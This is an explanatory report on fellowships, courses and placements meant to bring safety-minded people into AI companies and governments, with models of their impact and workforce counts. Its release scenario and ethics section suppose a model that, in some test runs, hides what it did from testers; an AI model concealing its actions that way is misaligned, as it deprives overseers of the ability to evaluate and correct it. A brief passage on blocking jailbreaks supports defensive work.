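# Training and selecting safety-minded decision-makers in AI companies and governments

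## What the programmes are and what they try to change

Non-profit organisations, universities and AI companies run courses, fellowships and selection processes that try to bring people who take the risks of powerful AI seriously into AI companies and governments, or to train people who already work there. Some organisers say they want to reduce the danger from advanced AI, while others mainly want to give governments more technical knowledge. Supporters and critics are both interested in the hope that an organisation with more safety-minded people will decide more carefully. "Safety-minded" here means giving substantial weight to the risk of severe harm from an AI system when deciding whether to build, test, release or regulate it.

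Suppose a frontier AI company, one that develops the most capable general-purpose models, has finished training a new model and is deciding whether to release it. In internal tests, the model carries out part of a cyberattack that earlier models failed at, and in a few runs it hides what it did from the testers. The results are ambiguous, and a competitor is about to launch a similar model. The company can release the model, release it with restrictions, test it for another month or withhold it.

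In the company, the chief executive usually holds the decision right, which is the formal authority to approve, delay or stop something, and the board of directors can overrule or dismiss the chief executive. Other people influence the decision through advice, such as the researchers who designed the tests, the manager who decides which results go into the summary, and the head of safety, who makes a recommendation. Governments tend to have less direct power over a single release. Legislators decide whether companies must test or report, ministers and heads of agencies decide how to apply the law, and technical bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute examine models and advise. Aides draft bills and prepare hearings. All these people count as decision-makers here because their approval, refusal or advice can change what a company or government does about a powerful AI system.

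The programmes reach people through courses, research fellowships, posts in government, and training for those already in office. A fellowship is a paid, time-limited programme that combines training with either research under a mentor or a post in an organisation.

### Courses

BlueDot Impact, a non-profit that started in London in 2022, offers one of the easiest ways into AI safety. Its free online course, *Technical AI Safety*, takes 30 hours, spread over six days or six weeks. In the six-week version, participants read and write for two to three hours each week, then join about eight others for a two-hour video discussion led by a specialist. Applicants need a basic understanding of how companies train language models, which a separate two-hour course teaches.

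The syllabus, which BlueDot Impact's *The technical challenge with AI* sets out, has one unit for each week:

- Week 1 explains why making AI safe is a hard technical problem.
- Week 2 covers training: choosing the data that a model learns from and teaching it to prefer some behaviour to other behaviour.
- Week 3 deals with evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do and what it tends to do. Participants study how Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta tests its models.
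- Week 4 introduces interpretability, the study of the computations inside a model.
- Week 5 assumes that some harm will get through and asks what defences could limit it.
- Week 6 is about careers. Participants write a one-page plan and look through jobs and fellowships.

Week 3 is the most relevant to the release decision. Someone who has done the reading should be able to look at a test report and ask what the testers left out, though they may not ask in a meeting where everyone else wants to launch. BlueDot Impact's staff also look for promising participants, introduce them to hiring managers and give small grants. BlueDot says it has trained more than 10,000 people since 2022 and raised $71 million, but its course page doesn't name the donors.

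A companion course, BlueDot Impact's *Frontier AI Governance*, is also free and takes about 40 hours. It suits people closer to government: lawyers, diplomats, national security staff and engineers curious about policy. Participants study competing proposals for governing AI, the pressures of a race between developers, and disputes such as how to treat models that anyone can download. They have to defend and revise their views.

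Engineers who want to do the technical work themselves can apply to ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, which ran its ninth course in London from 5 October to 6 November 2026. An optional first week covers the basics of neural networks. Participants then build and train a small language model and study its internals. They spend a week on reinforcement learning (training by reward), and the next week they write their own test and run it on current models. The course ends with a one-week research project. On most early days, participants program in pairs.

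ARENA takes about 30 people. It pays no stipend but covers travel, housing and meals. Applicants complete a form, a coding assessment and an interview, and the organisers say they like to see applicants "who genuinely care about AI safety". Part of the early funding came from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving. Longterm Wiki's *Conjecture — AI Safety Technical Program*, an unofficial compilation, records a grant of $223,569 for ARENA.

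### Research fellowships

MATS, an educational non-profit, pays people to do research on AI safety, security or governance under an experienced mentor. Its winter 2027 fellowship lasts twelve weeks, in Berkeley or London. Mentors come from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, among others, and from independent groups such as Redwood Research. Fellows get $6,400 a month, housing, meals and travel, and a computing budget of up to $16,000 a month for technical projects or $8,000 for other work. They can apply to stay for another six to twelve months at $7,680 a month, and more than 80% of those who apply are accepted.

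Applicants to MATS first choose one or more broad tracks. MATS's *Autumn 2026* lists seven, including empirical research, policy and governance, biosecurity, and the founding of new organisations. Those who advance then choose a mentor's project area. Depending on the mentor, they may face interviews, work tests, coding assessments or writing samples, according to MATS's *Summer 2025*. MATS does not require technical applicants to have worked in machine learning. It seeks policy applicants who know national security, cybersecurity or US-China relations.

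Two frontier companies run and fund their own fellowships. Anthropic has taken more than 200 fellows since early 2025. Its researchers pitch project ideas, the fellows choose and shape a project, and after four months they should have something to publish. The pay is much higher than at MATS. Anthropic offered its May and July 2026 cohorts $3,850 a week in the United States, or roughly $16,700 a month, plus about $15,000 a month for computing. Candidates go through a reference check, technical assessments, interviews and a research discussion. Constellation, which also runs a shared workspace in Berkeley, manages the applications.

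Anthropic's advertisement for its safety fellows asks for people "motivated by reducing catastrophic risks from advanced AI systems". USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026) lists five tracks in the wider scheme for January 2027: safety, security, economics and policy, reinforcement learning, and the performance of machine-learning systems. The last two are general engineering fields, so a count of "Anthropic fellows" may include people who don't work on safety.

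OpenAI (2026) announced a pilot fellowship on 6 April 2026, to run from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. Fellows receive a monthly stipend, computing support and a mentor, and must produce a paper, benchmark, dataset or similar work. The company asks for references and puts research ability and judgement ahead of credentials. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) noted that the announcement came hours after a *New Yorker* investigation reported that OpenAI had dissolved two of its internal safety teams.

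No fellow in these programmes decides whether to release a model. OpenAI gives its fellows no access to internal systems, and Anthropic's fellows work mainly with open-source models and public interfaces. A fellow can still affect a release through research. Anthropic credits one fellow with a method for blocking new jailbreaks (inputs that get round a model's safeguards) from only a handful of examples. The company says the method became a key part of the protections on some of its released models. Fellows can also affect releases by later taking a job in a target organisation. This is called a placement, and it is the outcome programmes most often count.

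### Posts in government

The Horizon Institute for Public Service places specialists in AI, biotechnology and other emerging technologies in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks in Washington, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). Applicants don't need policy experience, but they must show an interest in emerging technology and have the right to work in the United States. Accepted applicants take ten weeks of part-time remote policy training, according to Rutgers University, and then look for a host organisation.

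The fellows in the 2027 cohort choose which offices to approach in April and May, and Horizon makes introductions, comments on their applications and prepares them for interviews. Opportunity Desk (2026) lists a base salary of $78,000 for junior fellows, $130,000 for fellows and at least $190,000 for senior fellows, with another $17,000 in place of benefits. Horizon pays the salary once the placement begins, and the host office directs and supervises the work. A Senate committee can therefore gain a full-time AI specialist without paying for one. Critics have objected to this arrangement because donors fund the salary. Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists $2.9 million in seed money from Open Philanthropy and $11.8 million in 2023 from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

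TechCongress also pays technologists to work in Congress, but it grew out of a more general concern that legislators know too little about technology. Candidates send two essays, a policy memo and a résumé without their name on it, so the first reviewers do not know who they are. Two interviews and a reference check follow. TechCongress' *Application & Fellowship Resources* describes a three-week orientation on how Congress makes law, how committees divide their work, and how to write memos and oversight letters, with visits to universities, civil society groups and technology companies. Fellows spend the next three weeks finding a congressional office to work in, and all 95 so far have found one.

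TechCongress' early-career fellowship for 2027 runs from January to October and pays $6,500 a month. Fellows report to a senior member of staff, research policy questions, and help to organise hearings and write legislation, according to *The Congressional Innovation Fellowship*. People with at least eight years of experience can apply for a fellowship of about a year, which pays at a rate of $96,750, according to *The Senior Congressional Innovation Fellowship*. All fellows follow the ethics rules of the House and Senate and sign a statement that they have no conflict of interest.

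TechCongress and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, both run programmes that put knowledgeable people close to legislators, but only GovAI tries to select for something like safety-mindedness. The qualities TechCongress looks for include technical ability, leadership potential and skill in explaining technology to laypeople, but not concern about AI risk. GovAI's *DC Winter Fellowship 2027* asks for a serious interest in using one's career to help the world through the transition to advanced AI. GovAI pays these fellows $21,000 for three months.

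### Training for people already in office

Congressional staff already have jobs in government, so a course for them doesn't need to place them in one afterwards. Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (Stanford HAI) brings a group of them to California each summer. Staff from both chambers can apply. According to LegiStorm's *Stanford's AI boot camp continues to welcome congressional staffers* (2024), 24 attended in 2022, 32 in 2023 and 27 in 2024, when the two parties sent equal numbers.

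Stanford HAI's *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists fifteen sessions for the camp held from 10 to 12 August 2026, on subjects including data, chips, health care, robotics, schools, energy, national security and AI agents. One hour on the first afternoon covered making AI safe and robust, and the next hour covered governance. The dinner speakers included Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice. In their welcome letter, the organisers write about both guiding AI responsibly and keeping American leadership in it. Staff who attended could leave better informed and either more or less worried about AI. Best of AI's *Stanford University just schooled Congress on AI* reports that the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation provided most of the money for an earlier camp, and that a Stanford director said his division takes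 no corporate funding.

The *Congressional Technology & Policy Fellowship* at Georgetown University's McCourt School of Public Policy is a six-week pilot for staff who develop policy, draft bills or oversee programmes. The Hewlett and Packard foundations support it. Although it is called a fellowship, it is professional training, and participants keep their jobs. It teaches them how to write laws that agencies can carry out when so much depends on software. Its public description does not mention AI risk.

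Intelligence Rising is a tabletop role-playing exercise for present and future decision-makers, designed by researchers with links to the University of Cambridge. Participants play leaders of AI companies and governments. In each round they choose what to develop, what to regulate and whether to cooperate, and facilitators work out the consequences as the technology grows more powerful. A session lasts hours rather than weeks. Players feel competitive pressure themselves instead of hearing it described in a lecture. For example, holding back a model they have doubts about seems less sensible once another team announces that it will release one.

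### From volunteer camps to large fellowships

AI Safety Camp, which began in 2018, brought volunteers together in small teams to try doing research. Larger programmes followed in 2022, when BlueDot opened and Horizon began placing fellows. Programmes for congressional staff developed separately, out of technology policy. Stanford held a camp on cybersecurity in 2014 and its first one on AI in 2022, and by the summer of 2024 Johns Hopkins and Princeton were also teaching officials about AI, as Bloomberg Law's *AI Boot Camps Offer to Help Congress Navigate New Technology* (2024) reported.

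Government programmes have also responded to political opportunities. TechCongress' *AI Security Fellowship* aimed to place experienced technologists in federal agencies to help carry out President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

The programmes have grown quickly since then. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* reported 446 fellows over four years, and the call for winter 2027 reported 631 alumni. Between the two calls, MATS added an autumn cohort and moved to three fellowships a year. It has since opened a residency of 6 to 24 months for researchers with longer projects. *Senior Program Associate*, an early 2026 job advertisement from the Horizon Institute for Public Service, reported more than 80 placements since 2022 and a new cohort of 35, Horizon's largest.

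### How to tell whether a programme changed anything

Most programmes can report where their participants ended up, but this does not show what would have happened without the programme (the counterfactual). Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 of 100 fellows work on AI safety a year later, compared with 45 of 100 rejected applicants. The gap is 35 percentage points. If 60 of the fellows would have found such work anyway, the programme effect is 20 points. The other 15 points are a selection effect, because the people admitted already differed from those turned away. Nobody can observe the figure of 60 directly, so evaluators use different methods to estimate it.

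A randomised trial allocates places by lottery. If a lottery gives 100 places to 200 suitable applicants, those who get a place and those who don't are alike on average at the start, so a later difference too large to be luck comes from the programme. Organisers who want the best 30 people have reason to dislike this, because a lottery could leave some of them out.

An evaluator can estimate a programme's effect without a lottery by comparing applicants just above the admission cut-off with those just below it. This near-miss comparison assumes that someone who scored 71 is much like someone who scored 69. Evaluators learn little from it about the strongest candidates, who score far above the cut-off. It also needs many applicants close to the cut-off, which a course for 30 does not have, and it is unreliable if the near-misses join another programme.

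In a natural experiment, an event or rule outside the researchers' control determines who takes part in a programme. For example, one region might make a course compulsory for its officials a year before a neighbouring region does, and researchers can then compare how officials' conduct changed in each.

Self-report means asking participants what they learned or whether the programme changed their plans. It is inexpensive and sometimes the only evidence available. But people seldom know what they would have done without the programme, and an alumnus who hopes for a grant or a recommendation has a reason to rate it favourably.

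Studies that use different tests or scales need a common unit. A usual one is the effect size *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread:

*d* = (average of trained group − average of untrained group) ÷ standard deviation

If trained officials average 65 on a test, untrained officials average 60 and the standard deviation is 10, then *d* is 0.5. Researchers usually call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.5 means the average trained person scores above about 69% of the untrained group, and a *d* of 0.2 means that person scores above about 58%.

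There is no accepted measure of safety-mindedness, and people disagree about what one should capture. One official may worry most about a catastrophe that has never happened, while another worries about fraud and discrimination that already occur. An executive who releases a model of doubtful safety may believe that a less careful competitor would otherwise lead the field. Anyone who designed a questionnaire that scored this executive as careless would be taking a side in the disagreement. Asking applicants about their motives also helps little, because anyone who has read the programme's advertisement knows which answer will help them get in.

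Most studies therefore measure something easier to observe. AI safety programmes count the jobs their participants get. Ethics training is meant to improve how members of a profession recognise, judge and act on moral problems in their work. Studies of it use written test scores or, less often, records of misconduct. These measures differ in how closely they relate to the decision to release a model. A job title shows where someone works, a test score shows what they can recognise on paper, and a misconduct record shows what they did, though usually under rules far clearer than the question of when a model is safe enough to release.

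## Theory: how one person could change an organisation's decision, and why they might not

A programme can change a decision only through a chain of events. Someone has to take a relevant post that they would not have taken without the programme. The post must be one that would otherwise have gone to a less able or less safety-minded person. The newcomer then has to gain influence over decisions, and to use it successfully while a decision is still open. A simple formula multiplies these chances together:

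*expected decisions changed = N × (p₁ − p₀) × (1 − r) × q × v*

- N is the number of participants.
- p₁ is the share of them who take a relevant post, and p₀ is the share who would have done so without the programme.
- r is the replacement chance: the chance that the post would otherwise have gone to someone equally able and equally safety-minded.
- q is the share of the people added who gain a decision right or close access to someone who has one.
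- v is the chance that such a person's presence changes a given decision.

The invented programme described earlier could truthfully advertise that 80 of its 100 participants found relevant posts, but 60 would have found them anyway, so it moved 20 people. If r is 0.7, 14 of those 20 posts would otherwise have gone to someone just as good, which leaves 6 people added. If q is 0.1, an average of 0.6 of those 6 people gain real influence. If v is also 0.1, the programme changes an average of 0.06 decisions each time the organisations concerned face a choice of this kind, or about one decision in every 17 such occasions.

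The terms are multiplied together, so doubling any one of them doubles the result. They differ in how much they can change and how well they are known.

| Change to the invented example | Decisions changed per occasion |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.06 |
| 200 participants instead of 100 | 0.12 |
| 75% would have found posts anyway, instead of 60% | 0.015 |
| Replacement chance of 0.9 instead of 0.7 | 0.02 |
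| Half of those added gain influence, instead of a tenth | 0.30 |
| Influence changes half of decisions, instead of a tenth | 0.30 |

Organisers could increase the result most by raising q and v, each of which could grow tenfold before reaching its ceiling. Finding a post for every participant would only double the result. Most of the risk of overestimating comes from p₀ and r, because both are estimates and a modest error in either can remove most of the effect.

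One very senior person can outweigh everyone else. If one of the six people added becomes chief executive of a frontier company and changes half of its decisions, that person contributes 0.5 and the other five together contribute 0.05. The total is then about nine times the original estimate. A programme's value could therefore depend on one or two careers, and an evaluator who followed a typical cohort for a few years would probably miss them. Organisers should not necessarily recruit only likely chief executives, though, because someone with a real prospect of running an AI company probably had it before the programme began, so the difference between p₁ and p₀ may be close to zero for them.

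The calculation is different for people who are already in office, such as the congressional staff who attend Stanford's boot camp. They keep their posts, so placement and replacement no longer matter, and the effect is N × q multiplied by the increase in v from the training. If 30 staff attend, a fifth of them have close access to a decision, and the course raises v by one percentage point, the result is again 0.06. A short course that changes people very little could therefore have as much effect as a long fellowship if it reaches people with close access to decisions.

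The formula leaves out research that participants publish, and it counts changed decisions whether or not they changed for the better. A talented recruit might make a company more careful about one release and also help it build the next model sooner.

### From noticing a problem to acting on it

Someone can hold an influential post, care about safety and still change nothing. The psychologist James Rest explained such failures by arguing that moral action depends on four capacities, and that a well-meaning person can fail at any of them. Bebeau (2008), in *Promoting Ethical Development and Professionalism*, describes how she used Rest's framework to teach ethics to dental students at the University of Minnesota. The framework also applies to a researcher in an AI company who has seen test results in which a new model hid its actions from the testers.

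*Sensitivity* means recognising that a situation raises a moral problem, and seeing how each possible action would affect other people. Without it, the researcher might file the hidden actions as a fault in the test software and move on. Training can fail to build sensitivity because the cases in a course are already labelled as ethical problems, while at work the same facts may be one line in a long spreadsheet. Thomas Jones argued in 1991 that ethical decisions also depend on features of the issue itself, which he called its moral intensity, and *Putting the Pieces Back Together* builds this idea into Rest's model. A small chance of a disaster that has never happened, with victims nobody can name, is much easier to overlook than an injured customer.

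*Judgement* means working out which course of action is most justifiable. Rest warned that people can build elaborate arguments for what they already want to do. The researcher might reason, perhaps correctly, that a less careful competitor will launch next week anyway, so a quick release is the responsible choice. Training that improves people's reasoning could also make them better at finding excuses, especially if, as the psychologist Jonathan Haidt holds, people often act on intuition and find reasons afterwards.

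*Motivation* means putting moral concerns ahead of competing ones, such as income or loyalty to the organisation. The researcher may know that the release should wait but also hold shares that will gain value if it goes ahead. Students on a course make their commitment when it requires no sacrifice, so neither they nor their teacher can tell how much of it will last.

*Implementation* takes courage, persistence and a workable plan. The researcher may raise the problem once, lose the argument and let it drop, or write a careful memo to a manager who has no power to stop the launch. Reading about ethics gives no practice in this. Bebeau's students had to plan how they would handle eight difficult cases, rehearse with another student and write up what they would say.

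The four capacities don't form a fixed sequence. Bebeau says people can enter the process at any point. For example, someone may act on impulse, think about it afterwards and only then see what the problem was.

The model matters for training because improving one capacity may do little to improve another. Di You, a doctoral student at Minnesota, compared the scores of 120 dental students on tests of all four. The correlations between the tests ranged from 0.004 to 0.26, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Students who were good at spotting problems were at best slightly more likely to be good at dealing with them. Measurement error may partly explain the low correlations, since unreliable tests correlate weakly even when the abilities behind them are related. Another researcher put the motivation questionnaire's internal consistency, a measure of how well its items agree with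 one another, at only 0.56.

Bebeau also tested 41 dental practitioners whom a licensing board had disciplined and sent for ethics instruction, and found that 38 fell short on at least one capacity. That number is hard to interpret without the same tests on practitioners in good standing, some of whom would surely fall short too. The individual cases are more informative. Some of those disciplined for insurance fraud had manipulated the system to get treatment for patients they felt responsible for, not to enrich themselves. Eight others, disciplined for specialist work below the required standard, noticed problems well enough but scored poorly on judgement. A single course for all 41 would have taught many of them skills they already had.

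To see how this affects v, suppose the AI researcher has an 80% chance of noticing the problem, a 70% chance of judging it correctly, a 50% chance of putting it first and a 40% chance of acting effectively. Multiplying these gives an overall chance of about 11%, though the figures are invented and treating the steps as independent is a simplification. A course that made the researcher certain to notice the problem would raise the overall chance to 14%, while one that doubled the chance of effective action would raise it to 22%. Yet *The defining issues test and the four component model* (Bebeau, 2002) found that most studies of ethics in professional education measured only judgement.

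Effective action also depends on a person's colleagues. Bebeau describes workplaces where a shared belief that "everyone is doing it" discourages people from following their profession's rules. A trained person who joins such a workplace may change it, adapt to it or leave.

### Why organisations grow alike

A theory by the organisational psychologist Benjamin Schneider predicts trouble for the newcomer. He set it out in a 1987 article, *The People Make the Place*. Schneider (2020) restates it in *People Management in Work Organizations*, saying that an organisation is what it is because of who is attracted to it, whom it selects and who stays. On this view, accounting firms differ from advertising agencies because different kinds of people go into the two occupations.

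Attraction-selection-attrition theory describes a cycle. People apply to organisations where they expect to feel at home. Managers then choose applicants who seem to fit. Hires who turn out not to fit are more likely to leave. Each round makes the staff more alike, which affects who applies next. Founders can have a lasting influence because they choose the first staff, who help to choose the next.

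Someone who seriously doubts that fast AI progress is good for the world may never apply to a company where most staff believe it is. If they do apply, an interviewer may mistake their doubts for a lack of enthusiasm. If they get the job, they face repeated arguments with colleagues who find them obstructive, and a competitor or a university may offer them a job with less conflict. All of this can happen without anyone planning it or dismissing anyone. The formula above leaves out departures because it counts everyone who takes a post as still there when the decision comes. If 30% of the six people added left each year, about two would remain after three years.

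Attraction-selection-attrition creates a difficulty for programmes whether or not careful people feel at home in a company. Where they do, they tend to stay, but the company would probably have hired similar people anyway, so the replacement chance is high. A placement at a company where they feel out of place adds someone the company would not have found itself, but that recruit is less likely to stay. A programme would do best with an organisation between these two, or with one whose leaders want to change the kind of people it hires.

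It is less clear how far the theory is true. *Do People Make the Place?*, an early test, gave participants job offers from two organisations and asked them to accept one. If people seek out organisations that suit their personalities, the people who chose each one should have differed clearly. They differed only in their need for achievement and not in the other needs measured, which is weak support. However, the experiment covered only attraction, and the departure of people who don't fit matters more for a safety-minded recruit.

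Jackson and Chung (2008), in *The People Make the Place Complicated*, point out that other forces push organisations towards variety, including laws against discrimination in hiring. In the research they review, varied workforces have more conflict and higher turnover, but also more innovation and better strategic decisions. An employer therefore has a reason to keep someone who disagrees.

Jackson and Chung also question whether personality is always what divides people. Staff sort one another into insiders and outsiders by visible features such as occupation, and occupational groups often compete for resources and status. If a company puts its safety researchers in a separate team that competes with product teams for computing power, their colleagues may treat them as outsiders because of their team, whatever they believe. Spreading them across the company might help, but perhaps only for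 a while, because one study that Jackson and Chung describe found that visible differences mattered most when teams were new and that differences in attitude had more influence later.

### The argument that competition decides

Critics who emphasise incentives think training leaders is close to useless, even if every recruit stays, speaks up and reaches the top. They argue that a company that delays a model gives its rivals time to take its customers, and that investors and talented staff may leave too. Its board can replace the chief executive with someone who will move faster. If the board supports the delay, the company shrinks and a less careful one takes its place at the frontier. Either way, the companies at the frontier behave much as they would have under anyone else. These critics conclude that money would do more good if spent on changing the rules under which all companies compete.

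*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of such a race. In it, n teams compete to be first to build a very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). A team's score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

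μ determines how much skill counts compared with cutting corners. If μ is 10, a team that drops every precaution gains one point, while teams' capabilities can differ by up to ten. If μ is 0.2, a team with no precautions beats any rival that keeps all of them, however skilled.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

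The model then looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. In the simplest version, no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If all the teams have chosen the same s, one of them might consider lowering its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team, so the expected gain is ε × s × e/μ. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case its AI is now slightly more likely to cause a disaster, an expected loss of ε/n. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the loss:

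*s = μ ÷ (e × n)*, or complete safety if μ is at least e × n.

For two teams with μ = 1 and e = 1, the formula gives a safety level of 0.5 and an even chance of disaster. Each team's expected payoff is 0.25, compared with 0.5 if both took full precautions. Both teams would prefer the second outcome, but neither can bring it about alone.

### What a change of leaders does in the model

The model supports the critics' argument, but leaders' attitudes still affect its results through e. The scale fixes a team's own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, so e depends on how bad defeat seems compared with disaster. One leader might value winning at 100 and both defeat and disaster at 0, which gives an e of 1. Another might give winning and defeat the same values as the first leader but put disaster at −100. Defeat is then halfway between the best and worst outcomes, so e is 0.5. Greater fear of disaster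 among leaders therefore has the same effect in the model as less hostility to their rivals.

The table shows the chance of disaster when μ = 1, calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues for three states of knowledge.

| Teams | Enmity (e) | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
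| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Halving enmity reduces the risk in every case, but eliminates it only when there are two teams and neither knows any team's capability, including its own. With five teams, the risk remains at 60% or more. Knowledge of capabilities increases the risk because a team can then tell when it needs to take risks. A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners if it is weak. When everyone's capability is public, the best team's safety level equals its lead over the runner-up divided by its enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, it chooses a safety level of 0.2. A leader with half the enmity would choose 0.4, which still leaves a 60% chance of disaster.

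In the model, leaders have even less influence when skill matters little (low μ). If two teams that know nothing about capabilities compete with μ = 0.2, halving enmity lowers the risk only from 90% to 80%. As μ approaches zero, the teams abandon all precautions whenever enmity is above zero.

These results assume that every team's attitude changes by the same amount, but a training programme might reach the leaders of only one company. *Racing to the Precipice* mentions unequal enmity as a possible refinement but doesn't work it out. The model can be solved for this case with the same payoffs, two teams, μ = 1 and no knowledge of capabilities. If one team's enmity falls from 1 to 0.5 and the other's stays at 1, the first team raises its safety from 0.5 to about 0.78. Its rival now needs to cut fewer corners to stay ahead, so it raises its own safety to about 0.68. The chance of disaster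 falls from 50% to about 28%, and the more careful team's chance of winning falls from 50% to about 40%.

In this version of the race, one careful leader makes both companies safer, contrary to the view that restraint only helps reckless competitors win. The careful company loses more often, though, and the model includes no investors or board to punish it for that. The model also treats each team as a single decision-maker, so it cannot represent a researcher who persuades a chief executive or a manager who leaves a test result out of a summary.

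Precautions also may not always slow a team down. In *AI arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, readers suggested that AI systems may need some kinds of safety to work in the real world at all. Where customers avoid unreliable products, competition rewards some precautions, but it is less likely to reward precautions against a rare disaster that would mostly harm other people.

### How leaders can change the race itself

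Supporters of training leaders can reply that people's decisions partly determine the number of teams, the enmity between them and the rules of the contest. Armstrong and colleagues themselves suggest that nations and companies could reduce enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or agreeing on common aims, and that teams could merge. If five teams that know nothing about capabilities became two, with μ = 1 and e = 1, the chance of disaster would fall from 80% to 50%, even if nobody became more cautious about their own project.

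Agreements could move the teams away from the equilibrium, but they are hard to keep. Suppose two teams with μ = 1 and e = 1 have promised each other complete safety. Under the formulas above, a team's expected gain from a small first breach is twice its expected loss. Even a leader who signs sincerely has to worry that the other team will break the agreement, so it needs inspections or penalties. Inspections may also reveal how capable each team is, which can raise the risk in the model, but Armstrong and colleagues note that teams find it harder to trust one another when they keep their capabilities secret.

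Governments could also regulate the teams, and a reader in the LessWrong discussion proposed adding a regulator to the model. If a regulator could force every team to keep its safety at 0.9 or above, the chance of disaster could not exceed 10%, however many teams raced and however much they disliked one another. No team would fall behind its rivals by complying, because they would have to meet the same minimum. In practice, someone would have to define and measure safety well enough to enforce the rule, and companies could lobby against it or move their work abroad.

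People have to propose, negotiate and apply mergers, treaties and regulations, so the two sides have some common ground. Even a critic who thinks competition determines nearly every release decision could support training the officials who write the rules, or a chief executive who might ask for rules that bind everyone. In the formula, v may be lower for this work than for a single release, because many people have a say in a law and an agreement needs a willing partner. But one changed decision could affect every company in the race.

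## Headcounts and surveys: how many people there are

The replacement chance depends on how many suitable people already want the posts that a programme aims at. To estimate it, we need a count of people, a count of posts and some knowledge of what employers cannot find. There seems to be no count of the posts. Researchers have counted the people, but their totals vary several-fold depending on the definition.

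### The size of the field

The main count of people working on AI safety, from September 2025, is about 1,100 full-time equivalents (two half-time workers count as one). About 600 do technical research and 500 do other work, such as policy, governance and advocacy. The same author's estimate for 2022 was 400, including 300 in technical research.

For the 2025 count, the author searched for organisations with Google and an AI research tool, visited their websites and estimated how many people at each worked on AI safety. For company teams, the author estimated how many people were behind their published research. The technical list has 70 entries, including a few groups that have closed, and the non-technical list has 45.

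The individual figures are rough, some too low and others too high. A member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, listed with 10 people, put its technical staff at about 18. Someone at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, listed with 25, thought perhaps a quarter of them worked on governing very advanced AI. Apart Research appears twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. Readers also pointed out that the lists leave out many Chinese groups, as well as academics who do safety research without calling it that.

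The growth since 2022 is also less certain than it looks. The count of technical staff doubled in three years, and the count of non-technical staff rose fivefold. But about half of the 489 people on the non-technical list work at organisations founded before 2022. Those organisations may have grown, or the author may have counted more kinds of work the second time.

Other estimates are much higher. In *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, an article for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Qureshi (2026) estimates that "a few thousand" people are focused on the most important risks from advanced AI. She thinks 1,100 may be an undercount because it covers only organisations that describe their work as AI safety. Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, is confident that the number working on misalignment (AI systems pursuing aims their developers did not intend) is in the thousands,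 not the tens of thousands. Both estimates are informed judgements, but neither comes with a list that anyone could check.

Counts of safety staff at AI companies depend heavily on the definition. Olson (2026), in the Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, estimated that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI have roughly 373 full-time safety staff, or 3.4% of more than 11,000 employees, according to a summary, Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*. The September 2025 lists have about 105 people at the same four companies. Most of the gap comes from OpenAI, which has about 200 safety staff in Olson's estimate and 25 in the lists. Hiring in the six months between the two estimates can hardly explain an eightfold difference. Olson's estimate probably uses a broader definition, since a company can count people who stop users from making illegal images as safety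 staff, along with those who study whether a model deceives its testers.

A thorough count for 2026 does not seem to exist. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Żurek (2026) reviewed what people in the field had published about hiring over roughly three years. She listed a reliable 2026 headcount as missing information, and the latest estimate she considered high-quality was from 2023. Todd mentions that 80,000 Hours commissioned newer estimates from a skilled forecaster, but they remain unpublished. If technical staff kept growing at 21% a year, the rate in the 2025 count, there would be about 750 by now. This extrapolation assumes that funding and hiring continued as before.

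### How many people the programmes train

Żurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete research fellowships in AI safety in 2026. Kairos and Constellation, which were launching a programme of their own, give the same range and say it covers more than 20 research fellowships. Kairos is a small organisation that supports AI safety groups at universities. Neither publication shows how the range was calculated, so both figures may come from a single estimate.

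If the figure is right, the fellowships will train about twice as many people in one year as the 2025 count found in the whole field. The number of new workers will be smaller, for several reasons. Kairos and Constellation describe a usual route into research that goes from BlueDot's course to ARENA, then SPAR, a part-time research programme, and then MATS. Someone who takes that route in a single year could be counted several times. Some fellows are students who return to their degrees, and others already work in the field. Some fellows later leave the field, although the better-known programmes' own records suggest that most of their alumni stay.

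Żurek's unpublished data indicate that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. MATS, one of the most prestigious, accepts more than that. In MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026), the organisers report that 2,203 people applied for the summer 2026 fellowship and 126 received offers, which is 5.7%. Applicants could select more than one track:

| Track | Applied | Offered a place | Share |
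|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical research | 1,683 | 107 | 6.4% |
| Technical governance | 373 | 20 | 5.4% |
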